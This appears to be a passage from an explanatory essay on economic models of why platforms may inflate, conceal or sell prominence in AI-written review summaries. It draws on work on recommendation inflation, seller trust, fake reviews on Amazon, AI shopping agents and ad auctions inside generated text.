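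When prices are flexible, the information shoppers receive also affects price competition. If both sellers are honest, some shoppers learn that both kettles are good and buy the cheaper one, which pushes prices down. Each seller can still charge $100 to the 21% of shoppers for whom only its kettle is good, so each earns an average of $21 per shopper. If neither seller provides information, the kettles look identical and competition drives the price to zero.

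Sellers can weaken this competition if only one of them gives information. When shoppers get honest information about only one kettle, its seller charges between $91 and $100 to those who learn that it is good. The silent seller charges between $21 and $30 and sells mostly to the other shoppers. Together the sellers earn $48.30 per shopper, compared with $42 when both are honest. Berman and colleagues find that sellers end up with this arrangement when bad products have some value to buyers and good ones are fairly rare.

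As good products become more common, the informative seller moves from inflating to honesty, and then to concealing some of its good products. Berman and colleagues call this concealment "demarketing". It helps the seller by sending some shoppers to the silent rival, which then has less reason to cut its price.

### One platform, many summaries

Amazon writes the summaries for both competing kettles, so neither seller can win shoppers by making its own summary more honest. Berman and colleagues find that when prices are fixed and the platform takes a share of total sales, it inflates both sellers' summaries. In the kettle example, it would praise about 20% of bad kettles. That is less than the 35% a single seller would choose, because praising a second kettle adds no sale if the shopper would have bought the first anyway.

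When sellers can change their prices, the platform in the model never inflates. It either tells the truth or demarkets, and it often gives information about only one of the two sellers. In the kettle example, total revenue is $48.30 if the platform informs shoppers about one kettle and $42 if it informs them about both, so it prefers to inform them about one. If bad kettles are worth nothing and more than half of all kettles are good, the platform conceals some good matches so that sellers don't cut prices to compete for the same shopper.

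An outsider who looked only for excessive praise would miss this kind of distortion. The summary might describe one kettle's strengths in detail and describe a rival blandly, even though buyers liked both equally. Berman and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which might feature "ease of use" for one product and "sturdy" for its competitor. There is no evidence that Amazon picks features to keep prices up. A shopper who reads the reviews of both kettles would undo the effect.

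### Buyers who want different things

Berman and colleagues assume that all buyers value a good product equally. Peitz and Sobolev drop this assumption in *Inflated Recommendations* (2026) and find that a seller may inflate recommendations even when it can set any price and every buyer knows how often it inflates them.

Some buyers are picky and others are flexible. A picky buyer values the product at vh if it is a good match and at vl if it is a bad one, and the two are equally likely. A flexible buyer always values it at vm, which is less than vh but more than the average of vh and vl. Picky buyers of a kettle might be people with weak hands who need a lid that opens easily, while flexible buyers don't care about the lid. The shop knows whether the match is good, but it must charge everyone who buys through its recommendation service the same price.

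A picky buyer who gets an honest recommendation learns that the kettle is worth vh to her. At any price low enough to attract flexible buyers, she keeps a surplus of vh − vm. The shop wants that surplus but would lose the flexible buyers if it charged more, so it makes its recommendation less reliable and sells to additional picky buyers at the same price.

If the shop recommends the kettle to a share β of picky buyers for whom it is a bad match, a picky buyer who gets a recommendation values the kettle at

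(vh + βvl)/(1 + β).

She will pay vm as long as this is at least vm. The shop raises β until the two are equal, which gives

β = (vh − vm)/(vm − vl).

Let vh be $110, vm $80 and vl $30, and let each kettle cost the shop $75. The inflation rate is then (110 − 80)/(80 − 30) = 0.6, so the shop recommends the kettle to 60% of the picky buyers who would be disappointed by it. The shop also has a direct sales channel without recommendations, where the inconvenience lowers what buyers will pay by $10. Flexible buyers would pay only $70 there, less than the kettle costs the shop, so the shop doesn't use that channel.

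The shop's profit from 100 shoppers depends on how many are picky:

| Picky shoppers | Inflated, price $80 | Honest, price $80 | Honest, price $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $480 | $450 | $350 |
| 40 | $460 | $400 | $700 |

If there are 20 picky shoppers, the kettle suits ten of them. Honest recommendations at $80 would bring 90 sales at a $5 margin. Inflating the recommendations adds six sales and $30 of profit. Each of the six new buyers pays $80 for a kettle worth $30 to her, so together they lose $300, which equals the total gain of the ten picky buyers the kettle suits. Each of the six kettles costs $45 more to make than it is worth to its buyer, so the inflated recommendations destroy $270 of value while raising the shop's profit by $30.

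With 40 picky shoppers, the shop would rather give up the flexible buyers and charge $110 to the 20 picky ones with a good match. They will pay that much only if they are sure of the match, so the recommendations must be honest. The shop is indifferent when the profit it would lose on flexible buyers equals the value it would waste on bad matches. If α is the picky share, this happens when

(1 − α) × $5 = (α/2) × 0.6 × $45,

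or α = 5/18.5, about 27%. Inflation pays below that share and honesty pays above it.

This implies that the shop misleads people about a fault when few of them care about it and tells the truth when many do. For example, a summary might be reliable on battery life, which matters to most phone buyers, but unreliable on whether the phone works with a hearing aid. Proportional coverage would protect buyers as poorly here as it did with the kettle's loose handle.

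The shop would be honest if all buyers were picky, because it would then charge the full value of a good match and lose nothing to bad ones. If all buyers were flexible, recommendations would make no difference. Personalized pricing, with different prices for picky and flexible buyers, would also remove this reason to distort, but the shop would then take everything buyers had to gain.

### From personal recommendations to a shared summary

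Peitz and Sobolev describe recommendations tailored to each buyer, whereas a review summary is usually the same for everyone. Their results still hold for a single public recommendation if picky buyers all agree on whether a product is good. Their example is outdoor equipment that works in normal conditions but may fail in extreme ones. Only serious users need to know how it performs in extreme conditions, and a single public recommendation can mislead all of them. The platform also inflates recommendations in several versions of the model where tastes vary more, though only under certain conditions.

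The model assumes that buyers know the inflation rate. The justification is that early buyers publicly report both how the product worked and whether the shop recommended it, so later buyers can work out the rate. Amazon's reviewers describe the product but seldom mention what its summary said, so real shoppers probably know much less about the rate.

Production costs also affect whether inflated recommendations harm society. Suppose the kettle costs $25 to make, which is less than it is worth even to a disappointed picky buyer. Unless more than about 91% of buyers are picky, the shop still charges $80 and recommends the kettle to 60% of the bad matches. Each of those buyers still loses $50. But society gains $5 from each of these sales, so an economist who counted profits and buyers' gains equally would want the shop to recommend the kettle even more often. Inflated praise is likely to create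 a similar conflict for e-books, apps and other products that cost almost nothing to copy, because it can hurt the buyer while increasing the total gain.

### When the seller and the platform are separate firms

Most products on a marketplace belong to outside sellers. In Peitz and Sobolev's model, a platform chooses its recommendations and the share it takes of a seller's profit. The seller then sets prices on the platform and on its own website. The platform can threaten to make its recommendations useless if the seller lures flexible buyers to its website. Peitz and Sobolev prove that this threat, combined with the right profit share, leads to the same outcome as if one firm owned both businesses.

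Splitting the two firms therefore doesn't remove the incentive to inflate. The form of the fee doesn't matter in Peitz and Sobolev's model either, since a commission on the price, a charge per sale and a listing fee can all lead to the same result. Their platform takes account of the seller's costs because it can adjust its fee for each product, unlike the platform in the earlier example, whose 15% commission put its interests in conflict with the seller's.

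A seller's own website becomes useful if flexible buyers value the kettle at $90, as they do in one of Peitz and Sobolev's graphs. They would then pay $80 on the website, which covers the $75 cost. Inflation now raises the platform's profit only when fewer than about 57% of buyers are picky. Above that share, the platform is honest and takes all the profit from well-matched picky buyers, while flexible buyers use the seller's less convenient website.

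Some people also read recommendations on a marketplace and then buy directly from the seller. If 60 of 100 shoppers are picky, the platform would earn $1,050 from honest recommendations and $1,000 from inflated ones. But if a tenth of the picky shoppers with a good match buy on the seller's website instead, the platform earns only $945 from honest recommendations, so it switches to inflated ones. Accurate summaries are especially easy to use this way because they help readers wherever they buy.

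Advertising may give the platform another reason to recommend poor matches. In *Information Design of Online Platforms*, a platform mixes a well-matched product with many unmatched ones to make sellers compete for prominence. Matches are worse, but the platform gets a larger share of the sellers' profit.

### Would a rule requiring honest recommendations help?

An obvious remedy is to forbid the platform from recommending products to buyers for whom they are a bad match. Peitz and Sobolev find that this rule can raise or lower total welfare, meaning the combined gains of buyers, seller and platform. The following results are for 100 shoppers when flexible buyers value the kettle at $90:

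| | 30 picky, no rule | 30 picky, honesty rule | 48 picky, no rule | 48 picky, honesty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $1,000 | $680 | $1,000 | $840 |
| Seller | $350 | $595 | $260 | $260 |
| Buyers | $0 | $300 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $1,350 | $1,575 | $1,260 | $1,100 |

With 30 picky shoppers, the rule works as intended. The platform stops recommending the kettle to five badly matched buyers and still finds it worthwhile to serve the flexible ones. It must leave the seller a larger share of the profit, because the seller could instead charge picky buyers $110 on the platform and sell to flexible buyers on its website. The platform price stays at $90, so the 15 well-matched picky buyers gain $20 each.

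With 48 picky shoppers, that larger share would cost the platform too much, so it takes all the profit from the 24 picky buyers with a good match and lets the flexible buyers go to the seller's website. The rule prevents eight bad purchases that wasted $360 in total, but it costs each of the 52 flexible buyers $10 in inconvenience, a loss of $520. At these values, the rule raises total welfare when fewer than about 34.5% of buyers are picky and lowers it between 34.5% and 57%. Above 57%, the rule changes nothing because the platform is already honest.

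The platform bears the entire $160 loss in the second case. The seller earns the same as before, and buyers as a group still gain nothing, though eight of them no longer pay $90 for a kettle worth $30 to them. Peitz and Sobolev show that in their model the rule never reduces buyers' total gains, so their argument against it should persuade only a regulator who values a platform's profit as much as a shopper's money.

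Capping the platform's share of the seller's profit without regulating its recommendations can make inflation more common. With 60 picky shoppers, the platform is honest only because it can take all the profit from well-matched picky buyers. A 90% cap would reduce what it earns by being honest to $945. It would not affect the $1,000 the platform earns by inflating, because the platform then takes only about 83% of the seller's profit.

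A cap works better alongside the honesty rule. With 48 picky buyers, a cap of about 18% would remove the platform's reason to send flexible buyers away, and the rule would then raise welfare. A strict enough cap extends the range in which the rule helps from 34.5% to 50% picky buyers, but the cap and the rule together still lower total welfare when between 50% and 57% of buyers are picky.

A regulator could do best in the model by tying recommendations to prices. With 48 picky buyers, the regulator would require honest recommendations if the seller charged about $85.26 and useless ones at any other price. Every worthwhile sale would then happen on the platform, and buyers would gain $840. To choose that price, the regulator would need to know the kettle's cost, what each group would pay for it and how many buyers were picky. No authority could plausibly track this for millions of products.

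Evidence from a related rule is mixed. The United Kingdom regulated Amazon's recommendation algorithm to stop it from favoring the company's own offers. MSI's *Does Regulating Platform Recommendation Algorithms Help Sellers and Buyers?*, a summary of marketing research, reports that price competition increased, but mainly in niche markets with lower-rated products, while variety, purchases and average product ratings fell. The rule concerned whose offers Amazon featured, so its effects may not be a reliable way to predict those of a rule about how truthfully a platform describes products. The evidence does show that sellers and buyers change their behavior in ways that can offset some of a rule's benefit.

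### When sellers choose quality

The number of good kettles may depend on the summaries, because a maker has less reason to pay for a better lid if the platform will praise the bad one anyway.

In the original kettle shop, the price is $40 and shoppers need at least a 50% chance of a good kettle. Suppose each of 100 makers decides whether to pay for an improvement that turns a bad kettle into a good one. The cost varies evenly from maker to maker, and under honest summaries 30 of them pay for it. If the shop praises a share x of bad kettles, a bad kettle earns a share x of what a good one would, so the reward for improving falls by that share and the number of good kettles becomes 30(1 − x).

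The shop can now praise only about 28% of bad kettles, down from 43%, before shoppers stop believing it. About 22 makers improve their kettles, and the shop makes 43 sales. That is still 13 more than the 30 it would make by being honest, but inflation added 30 sales when quality was fixed.

The effect is larger when good products are common. If 60 of the 100 kettles were good regardless of the summaries, the shop would do best with vague summaries and sell to everybody. But if those 60 were good only because honest summaries rewarded their makers, vague summaries would remove the reward, so no maker would pay for the improvement and no shopper would buy. The shop's best choice would then be partial disclosure, with enough false praise to make about 64 sales instead of the 60 it would make with honest summaries. A small loss of trust or a few returned kettles could easily cancel that gain.

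This restraint works slowly, because a manufacturer must first notice that improvements no longer lead to better summaries and then needs months to redesign a lid. A platform that judges its summaries by this quarter's sales would see the extra sales long before the decline in quality.

### Which conditions apply to review summaries?

The table collects the conditions from these models, together with Acemoglu and colleagues' finding about faults that stay hidden.

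| Distortion pays more when | Honesty pays more when | Review summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Prices stay put as summaries change | Prices follow what praise is worth | Favor distortion in the short run |
| Buyers differ but pay one price | Buyers are alike, or each group pays its own price | Favor distortion for most products |
| Few buyers care about the fault | Many buyers care about it | Vary by fault |
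| The platform takes a share of revenue | The platform bears the product's cost | Favor distortion for outside sellers' goods |
| One platform describes all the rival products | Sellers compete through their own descriptions | Favor distortion, or silence about some products |
| Many readers are naive | Most readers allow for the motive | Probably favor distortion |
| Faults take a long time to appear | Buyers find faults quickly | Vary by product |
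| Quality is fixed | Makers respond to how summaries treat quality | Favor distortion at first, honesty later |

Review summaries plausibly meet most of the conditions for distortion, but the size of the incentive is unknown. Nobody outside the companies knows how many readers are naive or how quickly sellers adjust their prices when a summary changes. The models also leave out product returns.

The company is most likely to misjudge the condition on prices. Suppose a platform with honest summaries and $100 kettles tests an inflated version on some of its shoppers. They can't tell that the summaries have changed, so they trust the praise as much as before and buy 60 of every 100 kettles at $100 each, instead of 30. Revenue from these shoppers doubles, and the company adopts the inflated version for everyone. Once shoppers learn that half the praised kettles are bad, they will pay only $50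 each, and revenue returns to where it started. A test lasting a few weeks would end before the price fell.

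## What keeps a platform from distorting without limit?

A short sales test also misses the costs of distortion that take longer to appear. Honest sellers may leave, disappointed buyers may shop less, and rival platforms may attract customers with better information. These costs restrain a platform only if someone notices what the summaries have done. A buyer with a bad kettle, for example, may never connect it to the summary she read before buying it.

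### Honest sellers leave

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, model a marketplace whose sellers can switch between honesty and cheating. A good seller delivers what the buyer paid for, while a bad one keeps the money and delivers nothing. The platform labels each seller "good" or "bad", and buyers see only the label. Four numbers describe the market:

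- a, the true-positive rate, is the share of good sellers that the platform labels good.
- b, the false-positive rate, is the share of bad sellers that it labels good.
- r is what the buyer and the seller each gain from an honest sale. It is less than 1, which is what a bad seller gains from a sale and what the buyer loses.
- c is the commission a seller pays on each sale.

The false-positive rate corresponds to the share of bad kettles that the shop praised. The number of good sellers depends on the labels, because sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more.

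Suppose nearly all sellers are good. Buyers then ignore the labels and buy from everyone, so bad sellers earn more (1 − c per sale instead of r − c) and their numbers grow. If too many sellers are bad, buyers avoid everyone labeled bad. A good seller then earns a(r − c) on average and a bad one earns b(1 − c), so good sellers recover as long as

a(r − c) > b(1 − c).

The market settles where buyers are indifferent about buying from a seller labeled bad. Let g be the share of sellers who are good. Good sellers labeled bad make up g(1 − a) of the market, and bad sellers labeled bad make up (1 − g)(1 − b). Buyers are indifferent when r × g(1 − a) = (1 − g)(1 − b), which gives

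g = (1 − b)/(r(1 − a) + (1 − b)).

If the inequality fails, cheating pays better even when buyers trust the labels. Good sellers then dwindle until nobody buys, and the platform earns nothing.

The table uses r = 0.85, c = 0.72 and a = 0.9. Buyers always buy from sellers labeled good and buy half the time from sellers labeled bad.

| Share of bad sellers labeled good (b) | Share of sellers who are good | Sales per 100 visits | Buyers' total gain per 100 visits |
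|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 91.5 | 70.5 |
| 0.2 | 90.4% | 91.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.4 | 87.6% | 91.9 | 62.0 |
| Above 0.42 | Falls until trade stops | 0 | 0 |

Mislabeling more bad sellers as good raises revenue because a bad seller labeled good always makes the sale, and this outweighs the small fall in the number of good sellers. But mislabeling 40% of bad sellers instead of none raises sales by only about half a percent and cuts buyers' gains by 12%. Trade collapses at 42%, so a cautious platform would hardly take that risk for such a small gain.

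A platform has more to gain from inflation when it is bad at recognizing good sellers. If it labeled only 60% of them good, inflation could raise sales by about 3% before trade collapsed. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin show that if it recognized all of them, it would earn the same at any false-positive rate below the limit.

That limit is a(r − c)/(1 − c), so it depends on how much honest sellers have left after commission. Here 1 is the price, which a bad seller who sends nothing keeps in full before commission, and c is 0.15, the commission in the kettle example. If honest sellers make half the price before commission (r = 0.5), trade collapses at a false-positive rate of about 0.37. If they make only 20% (r = 0.2), the margin on a kettle bought for $32 and sold for $40, it collapses at about 0.05. These figures are rough because the model assumes buyers gain as much as sellers, but they suggest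 inflation would drive out honest sellers of low-margin goods first.

### Paying to mislabel bad sellers

The platform in those examples could choose its accuracy for free. In a more realistic version of the model, it starts with a basic system that labels 60% of good sellers and 40% of bad ones as good, and pays more the further it improves on that. Recognizing every good seller would be infinitely expensive, so some good sellers are always mislabeled, which is the condition under which inflation raises revenue.

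Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find that over a wide range of values for r, the platform earns most by spending money to raise both the share of good sellers it labels good and the share of bad sellers it labels good. It recognizes more good sellers than the basic system would, but also labels more than 40% of bad sellers good. They describe this as paying to reduce accuracy, but accuracy falls only for bad sellers and improves for good ones.

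As changing a summarizer's accuracy gets cheaper, the most profitable false-positive rate (the share of bad products that it praises) tends to rise, because the extra commission more easily covers the expense. A platform with a better AI summarizer could tell good products from bad and still prefer to praise some of the bad ones.

These results assume a fixed commission. When the platform can set its own, it typically does best in the examples by taking more than 80% of what an honest seller gains from a sale. Honest sellers then have so little left that they can't survive much competition from cheats mislabeled as honest, so the platform cuts the false-positive rate below the 40% it could have had at no cost. Buyers benefit from this accuracy at the sellers' expense. A low commission can therefore encourage inflation, as the profit cap did in Peitz and Sobolev's model. A platform that has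 to compete for sellers may not be able to charge a high enough commission to make honesty its best policy.

Sellers can respond to distortion without reading any summaries, because they only need to notice that honesty is no longer profitable. But distortion hurts the platform only if buyers respond too. In the model, buyers know both labeling rates and the share of good sellers. Naive buyers would keep buying praised products even after every good seller had left, and the platform would keep collecting its commission.

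The limit would also be looser for most real products. A kettle with a sticking lid still boils water and costs money to make, so its seller gains less from cheating buyers than one who ships an empty box. Honest sellers could therefore survive more false praise than in the examples.

### Buyers blame the marketplace

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that eBay buyers judged the whole marketplace by single purchases. A buyer let down by one seller was less likely to return to eBay at all, so other sellers lost business too.

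eBay's ratings did little to prevent this because nearly every seller had an almost perfect score. Nosko and Tadelis proposed a measure called effective percent positive, which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those that buyers never rated. Unhappy buyers often say nothing, so silence carries information that the ordinary score throws away. In a large experiment, eBay promoted sellers who did well on this measure, and buyers became more likely to return.

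In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) applies the argument to AI review summaries. Summaries that are more positive than the reviews can mislead buyers into choosing products that aren't good, and those buyers may then think less of the marketplace. He asks whether AI could summarize reviews without this bias, as the "effective percent positive" measure does for ratings.

Losing a customer can cost a platform much more than one commission. Suppose a platform earns $6 per sale, and a kettle buyer would otherwise make 20 more purchases. Losing her costs $120, so selling her a bad kettle is profitable only if the chance that she will leave is below 5%. The kettle's seller bears almost none of this cost, so the platform has more reason than the seller to keep her satisfied. But if she blames the kettle's brand and buys another brand on the same platform, the platform loses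 little or nothing.

This restraint can work even if she never thinks about the summary, as long as she blames the marketplace. But the cost is then hard for the company to see. To measure it, the company would have to show one group of shoppers more accurate summaries for a year or more, then compare how many in each group were still buying.

She would need much longer to learn to distrust the summaries themselves. If one purchase in ten disappointed her when summaries were honest and two in ten when they were inflated, she would need more than 70 purchases to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence.

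### What fake reviews cost Amazon

Fake reviews are the closest comparison that researchers have measured in detail. Like inflated summaries, they make products look better than they are, and shoppers who know about them trust all reviews less. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) estimates how both effects changed what Amazon shoppers bought and what Amazon earned.

Some Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit typically bought the product, left a five-star review that Amazon marked as a verified purchase, and got the money back through PayPal. Research assistants monitored the groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. On average, an estimated 47% of these products' reviews were fake, which raised their ratings by about 0.7 stars. The products were also worse than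 competing products whose sellers didn't buy reviews. A genuine reviewer had an estimated 41% chance of a five-star experience with them, compared with 64% for the competing products.

Shoppers in two tests knew that fake reviews were common but could barely tell which products had bought them. In July 2023, 401 people each looked at ten Amazon product pages and estimated the chance that each product had bought fake reviews. Their estimates averaged 42% for products that had and 39% for products that hadn't. In a later test, 100 other people could also read reviews of the products, and their estimates averaged 35.2% and 34.8%.

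The payment rule makes the exact percentages less reliable. A participant who answered x% earned x cents if the product had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if it hadn't. Someone who believed the chance was 40% would earn most on average by answering zero. This problem affects both groups of products, so it is unlikely to explain why participants could barely tell them apart. When Gandhi and colleagues asked directly how many products in 100 had bought fake reviews, the average answer was 31, while 19% of the products in their data had done so.

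They then built a structural model, a set of equations for how shoppers choose and sellers set prices, to simulate hypothetical markets. A shopper in the model judges a product's likely quality from its rating and number of reviews, allowing for the chance that some reviews are fake. She weighs that against the price and the product's position in the search results. The team estimated shoppers' preferences from weekly Amazon data, then removed the fake reviews, shoppers' suspicion of reviews, or both, and let sellers change their prices.

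Fake reviews and the resulting suspicion raised unit sales of products whose sellers bought them by 25.4% and lowered sales of honest products by 4.1%, compared with a market that had neither. *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, in UCLA Anderson Review, reports similar later estimates of a 27.2% gain and a 4.4% loss. Shoppers lost an average of about 15 cents each in the 2024 draft's detailed results, though its introduction gives 24 cents.

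False information caused nearly all the harm. On its own, it reduced shoppers' total welfare by about 0.8%, while suspicion alone raised it by about 0.15%, because good products stood out less and had to compete more on price. Distrustful shoppers also make mistakes, but these tend to be small ones between products of similar value.

### Why the platform polices too little

The simulations also gave Amazon's revenue from the products in the sample, in millions of dollars:

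| | Shoppers trust reviews fully | Shoppers remain suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| No fake reviews | 18.77 | 18.44 |
| Fake reviews present | 18.90 | 18.59 |

In the actual market, shown in the bottom right corner, Amazon earns about 1% less revenue than in the top left, where there are no fakes and no suspicion. The 2024 draft's text describes this as a slight gain, which contradicts the draft's table. The revised version, *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025), concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform.

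That harm still gives Amazon little reason to remove fake reviews. If it removed them all and shoppers stayed as suspicious as before, revenue would fall from $18.59 million to $18.44 million. Removing them would also cost Amazon money if shoppers already trusted the reviews fully. In both cases, the sales that fakes generate are worth more to Amazon than the sales they take from honest products. Amazon gains only from higher trust, and it would gain most if shoppers became trusting while the fakes stayed.

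Gandhi and colleagues think this last outcome is probably impossible to sustain, since shoppers would eventually notice that products were worse than their ratings. They suggest that the most profitable policy in the short run is to advertise strict enforcement and remove only enough fakes to make the claim believable. Removing fakes quietly, which UCLA Anderson Review describes as Amazon's current practice, hurts revenue most. Amazon does it anyway, so it must expect benefits that the model leaves out or have reasons other than immediate revenue.

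Even if trust recovered as soon as the fakes disappeared, Amazon would gain only about $180,000 in this sample, while shoppers would gain about $1.08 million. A company that weighed only its own gain would stop spending more on enforcement long before the extra spending stopped being worthwhile for the company and its shoppers combined.

The model may understate Amazon's interest in honesty. Shoppers in the model can decline to buy, but disappointed buyers don't shop less at the site for years afterward, as they do on eBay. The model also treats shoppers' suspicion as given, rather than growing with each bad purchase.

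AI summaries create the same mismatch between accuracy and reward. If Amazon made its summaries more accurate and nobody noticed, it would lose the sales that false praise had brought without gaining any trust. The problems of fake reviews and inaccurate summaries also overlap if summaries give fake reviews extra weight, as Zhai and Ching argue. Shoppers might find an inflated summary even harder to spot than a fake review, because a summary leaves out the dates, wording and reviewer names that could raise doubts.

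### A platform that punishes false praise

A platform could also protect buyers from persuasive sellers. *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2024) studies a platform that tries to make its users as well off as possible. The seller knows whether the product is good, and the platform knows how much each user would gain from a good one. The platform decides how much to tell the seller about the users, and the seller then decides how often to recommend a bad product.

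A seller may distort less if it can't tell how much each shopper stands to gain. The original kettle shoppers, who gain $20 from a good kettle, will buy on the seller's praise as long as it praises no more than 3/7 of the bad ones. Suppose half the shoppers are keener and gain $40 from a good kettle, so they would still buy if the seller praised 6/7 of the bad ones. A seller who could recognize the keen shoppers would praise that many to them, leaving them with no net gain. A seller who can't tell the two groups apart does better by praising 3/7, which makes 60 sales per 100 shoppers. Praising 6/7 would lose the ordinary shoppers and make only 45 sales. At 3/7, every 100 keen shoppers gain $600 in total. Personalized summaries could likewise be worse for keen buyers than one summary for everyone, if the platform writing them is also trying to make the sale.

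A platform that deals with the same sellers repeatedly can also demand that they tell the truth in certain cases and permanently suspend any it catches lying. The less a suspended seller can earn elsewhere, the more honesty the platform can demand.

Suppose a seller makes $6 on each kettle, averages $1.80 per visitor when honest, and would average $0.60 if suspended. One lie earns her $6 but, if the platform catches it, costs her $1.20 for every later visitor. If the platform catches every lie, she will tell the truth as long as she cares about more than five later visitors. If it catches only one in ten, she must care about more than 50. Arieli and colleagues also find that the platform's best policy becomes less effective as the seller becomes less patient.

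Enforcement depends on learning after the sale whether the product was good, and Arieli and colleagues point to reviews and return rates as ways to do so. A marketplace is well placed to collect this evidence and could compare a summary with what buyers later reported, without relying on any single buyer to connect the two. But when the marketplace writes the summary itself, it is both the persuader and the enforcer, and is unlikely to suspend itself. Someone else would have to keep the record and be able to send buyers elsewhere.

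### Rivals that compete through an AI agent

Rival platforms could discourage distortion by offering better information, but many shoppers check only one site. Software that shops for a user can ask several sites at once. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which an AI agent asks six platforms for a recommendation. Each platform proposes one product and explains why it suits the user. The agent ranks the proposals and shows the best three to a simulated user, who buys one or none.

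The requests came from real Amazon histories for musical instruments, video games, and sports and outdoor goods. For each request, the researchers hid a product that the customer had bought and rated at least four stars. They could then count how often the simulated user bought it.

Two of the six platforms stressed evidence and limitations when describing their products, two balanced benefits against drawbacks, and two were promotional, writing confident, mostly positive descriptions without inventing product features. The promotional pair made only a third of the proposals but took 73–78% of the agent's first places, so each won about six times as many as each of the other platforms. A platform that switched from honest to promotional descriptions would have gained a great deal, so competition by itself rewarded distortion.

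Promotional descriptions also increased sales overall. When all six platforms used them, simulated users made a purchase about 10 percentage points more often than when all six were strict.

Hong and colleagues then gave the agent a memory. After each purchase, the system compared the platform's description with a simulated review by the buyer and recorded whether the description had been reliable. A disclosed drawback didn't count against the platform, but an important one that it had hidden or played down could. The agent saw up to ten recent records for each platform but never learned which style the platform was using.

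With this memory, the promotional platforms' share of first places fell to 36–41%. Users bought the hidden product about 5.8 percentage points more often, which suggests that they got better matches. The share of first places also fell with four different AI models judging the proposals. But 36–41% is slightly more than the third that promotional platforms would get if style made no difference, so a platform gained nothing by being stricter than its rivals.

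More competitors didn't help either. When the number of platforms rose from six to 24, with the agent's memory still on, the hidden product was more likely to be among the proposals, but users bought it about 13 percentage points less often. The agent could still show only three products, and it missed good proposals among the others.

The agent keeps each product's original description and checks it against how the product turned out, which human buyers rarely do. It also had a lot of data to learn from, because the main comparison used 12 simulated users and 1,200 shopping rounds in each product category, or about 100 rounds per user. Few people buy that many products in a category such as musical instruments, so a real agent would need to combine evidence across many kinds of products or share records with other users' agents. Platforms would then have a reason to fake the feedback.

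The buyers and their reviews were simulated, and each platform kept the same style throughout. A real platform could behave well until it had a good record, then exaggerate about the products whose faults take longest to appear. The check also requires an agent that works for the shopper. Amazon's assistant could keep the same kind of record, but Amazon would decide what counted as a broken promise and whether to recommend a rival's kettle.

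## What changes when the summary itself carries advertising?

The platforms in the earlier models earn money when a reader buys something. Advertisers may also pay for attention, and AI summaries give platforms a new way to sell it. A search engine sells ad space beside its results. Advertisers write the ads, an auction determines which ones appear and in what order, and the ordinary results stay the same whoever pays. When an AI system writes the answer, payment could affect how many words each product gets, which of its strengths the answer mentions, and whether a cheaper rival appears at all. Readers can skip a separate ad, but they can't tell which parts of an answer were paid for unless the platform marks them.

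### How bids become words

*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google Research, describes how a platform could auction advertising inside generated text. In an ordinary ad auction, the platform can predict how often people will click the ad in second place on a list. When ads appear in a generated paragraph, the language model writes only after the auction ends, so nobody knows in advance what the winning ads will look like. The auction therefore sells prominence, a number that sets how much of the reader's attention each ad should get.

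1. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the platform predicts how often readers would click the ad if it appeared alone.
2. The auction multiplies the two numbers, ranks the ads by the result, and gives each ad a share of the total prominence.
3. The language model writes the summary to match those shares. In the version that Dubey and colleagues tested, an ad's prominence is its share of the words.

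Advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them, as long as the system meets four conditions. A higher bid must never reduce an ad's prominence, more prominence must never reduce its clicks, the click predictions must be right on average, and the platform must charge according to a standard formula from auction theory.

One example uses the query "learning golf", a 60-word limit, and three ads, one each for a beginners' clinic, video lessons and a children's program. Each ad's score is its bid times its predicted click rate, times a discount for its place in the summary (1 for first, 0.9 for second and 0.81 for third). Each ad gets a share of the words equal to its squared score divided by the sum of the squared scores.

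| Ad | Bid × click rate, near-equal ads | Words | Bid × click rate, unequal ads | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners' clinic | 0.645 | 25 | 0.764 | 35 |
| Video lessons | 0.641 | 20 | 0.710 | 25 |
| Children's program | 0.617 | 15 | 0.113 | 0 |

The squaring comes from assuming that clicks grow with the square root of an ad's word count, so four times the words bring twice the clicks. The auction adds words to each ad until one more word would be worth the same anywhere in the summary. If clicks grew in direct proportion to word count, the ad with the highest score would get all 60 words.

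Squaring magnifies differences in what advertisers pay. If two kettle makers have equal click rates and one bids twice as much, the higher bidder gets about 50 of the 60 words. An ordinary list would have shown both ads in full. In the golf example, a parent looking for a child's first lessons would not learn from the second summary that the children's program exists.

The auction maximizes the total value of clicks to advertisers, so the reader's interests count only when they affect what she clicks. Dubey and colleagues point out that the same method could combine user reviews, with a measure of each reviewer's reputation replacing the bids. The platform could give reliable reviewers more space, but it could also favor reviews that lead to sales.

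The evidence for this design is limited to simulations. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro model wrote ads for 1,000 made-up queries and then summarized the ads. The simulations used a formula based mostly on the length of each summary in place of real readers' clicks. The auction produced more value than giving every ad equal space or printing ads in full until the space ran out. Its advantage shrank as the word limit rose, because more of the original ads fit without summarizing.

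### Ads that have to beat the ordinary answer

The golf summary contains nothing but ads. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, add the ordinary material that the model would use without advertising, such as an encyclopedia page, and make the ads compete with it. An ad may enter the auction only if its bid per click is at least

rᵢ = f̂(q₀)/qᵢ.

Here qᵢ is the ad's relevance to the question, q₀ is the relevance of the ordinary material, and f̂(q₀) is the value of that material in the same units as the bids. Han and Dai assume that an ad's chance of a click is proportional to its relevance, so relevance times bid measures the ad's value. The rule requires this product to be at least f̂(q₀).

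If the ordinary material is worth $0.60, an ad with a relevance of 0.3 must bid at least $2 per click, and one with a relevance of 0.1 must bid at least $6. The minimum rises for every ad as the ordinary material becomes more useful.

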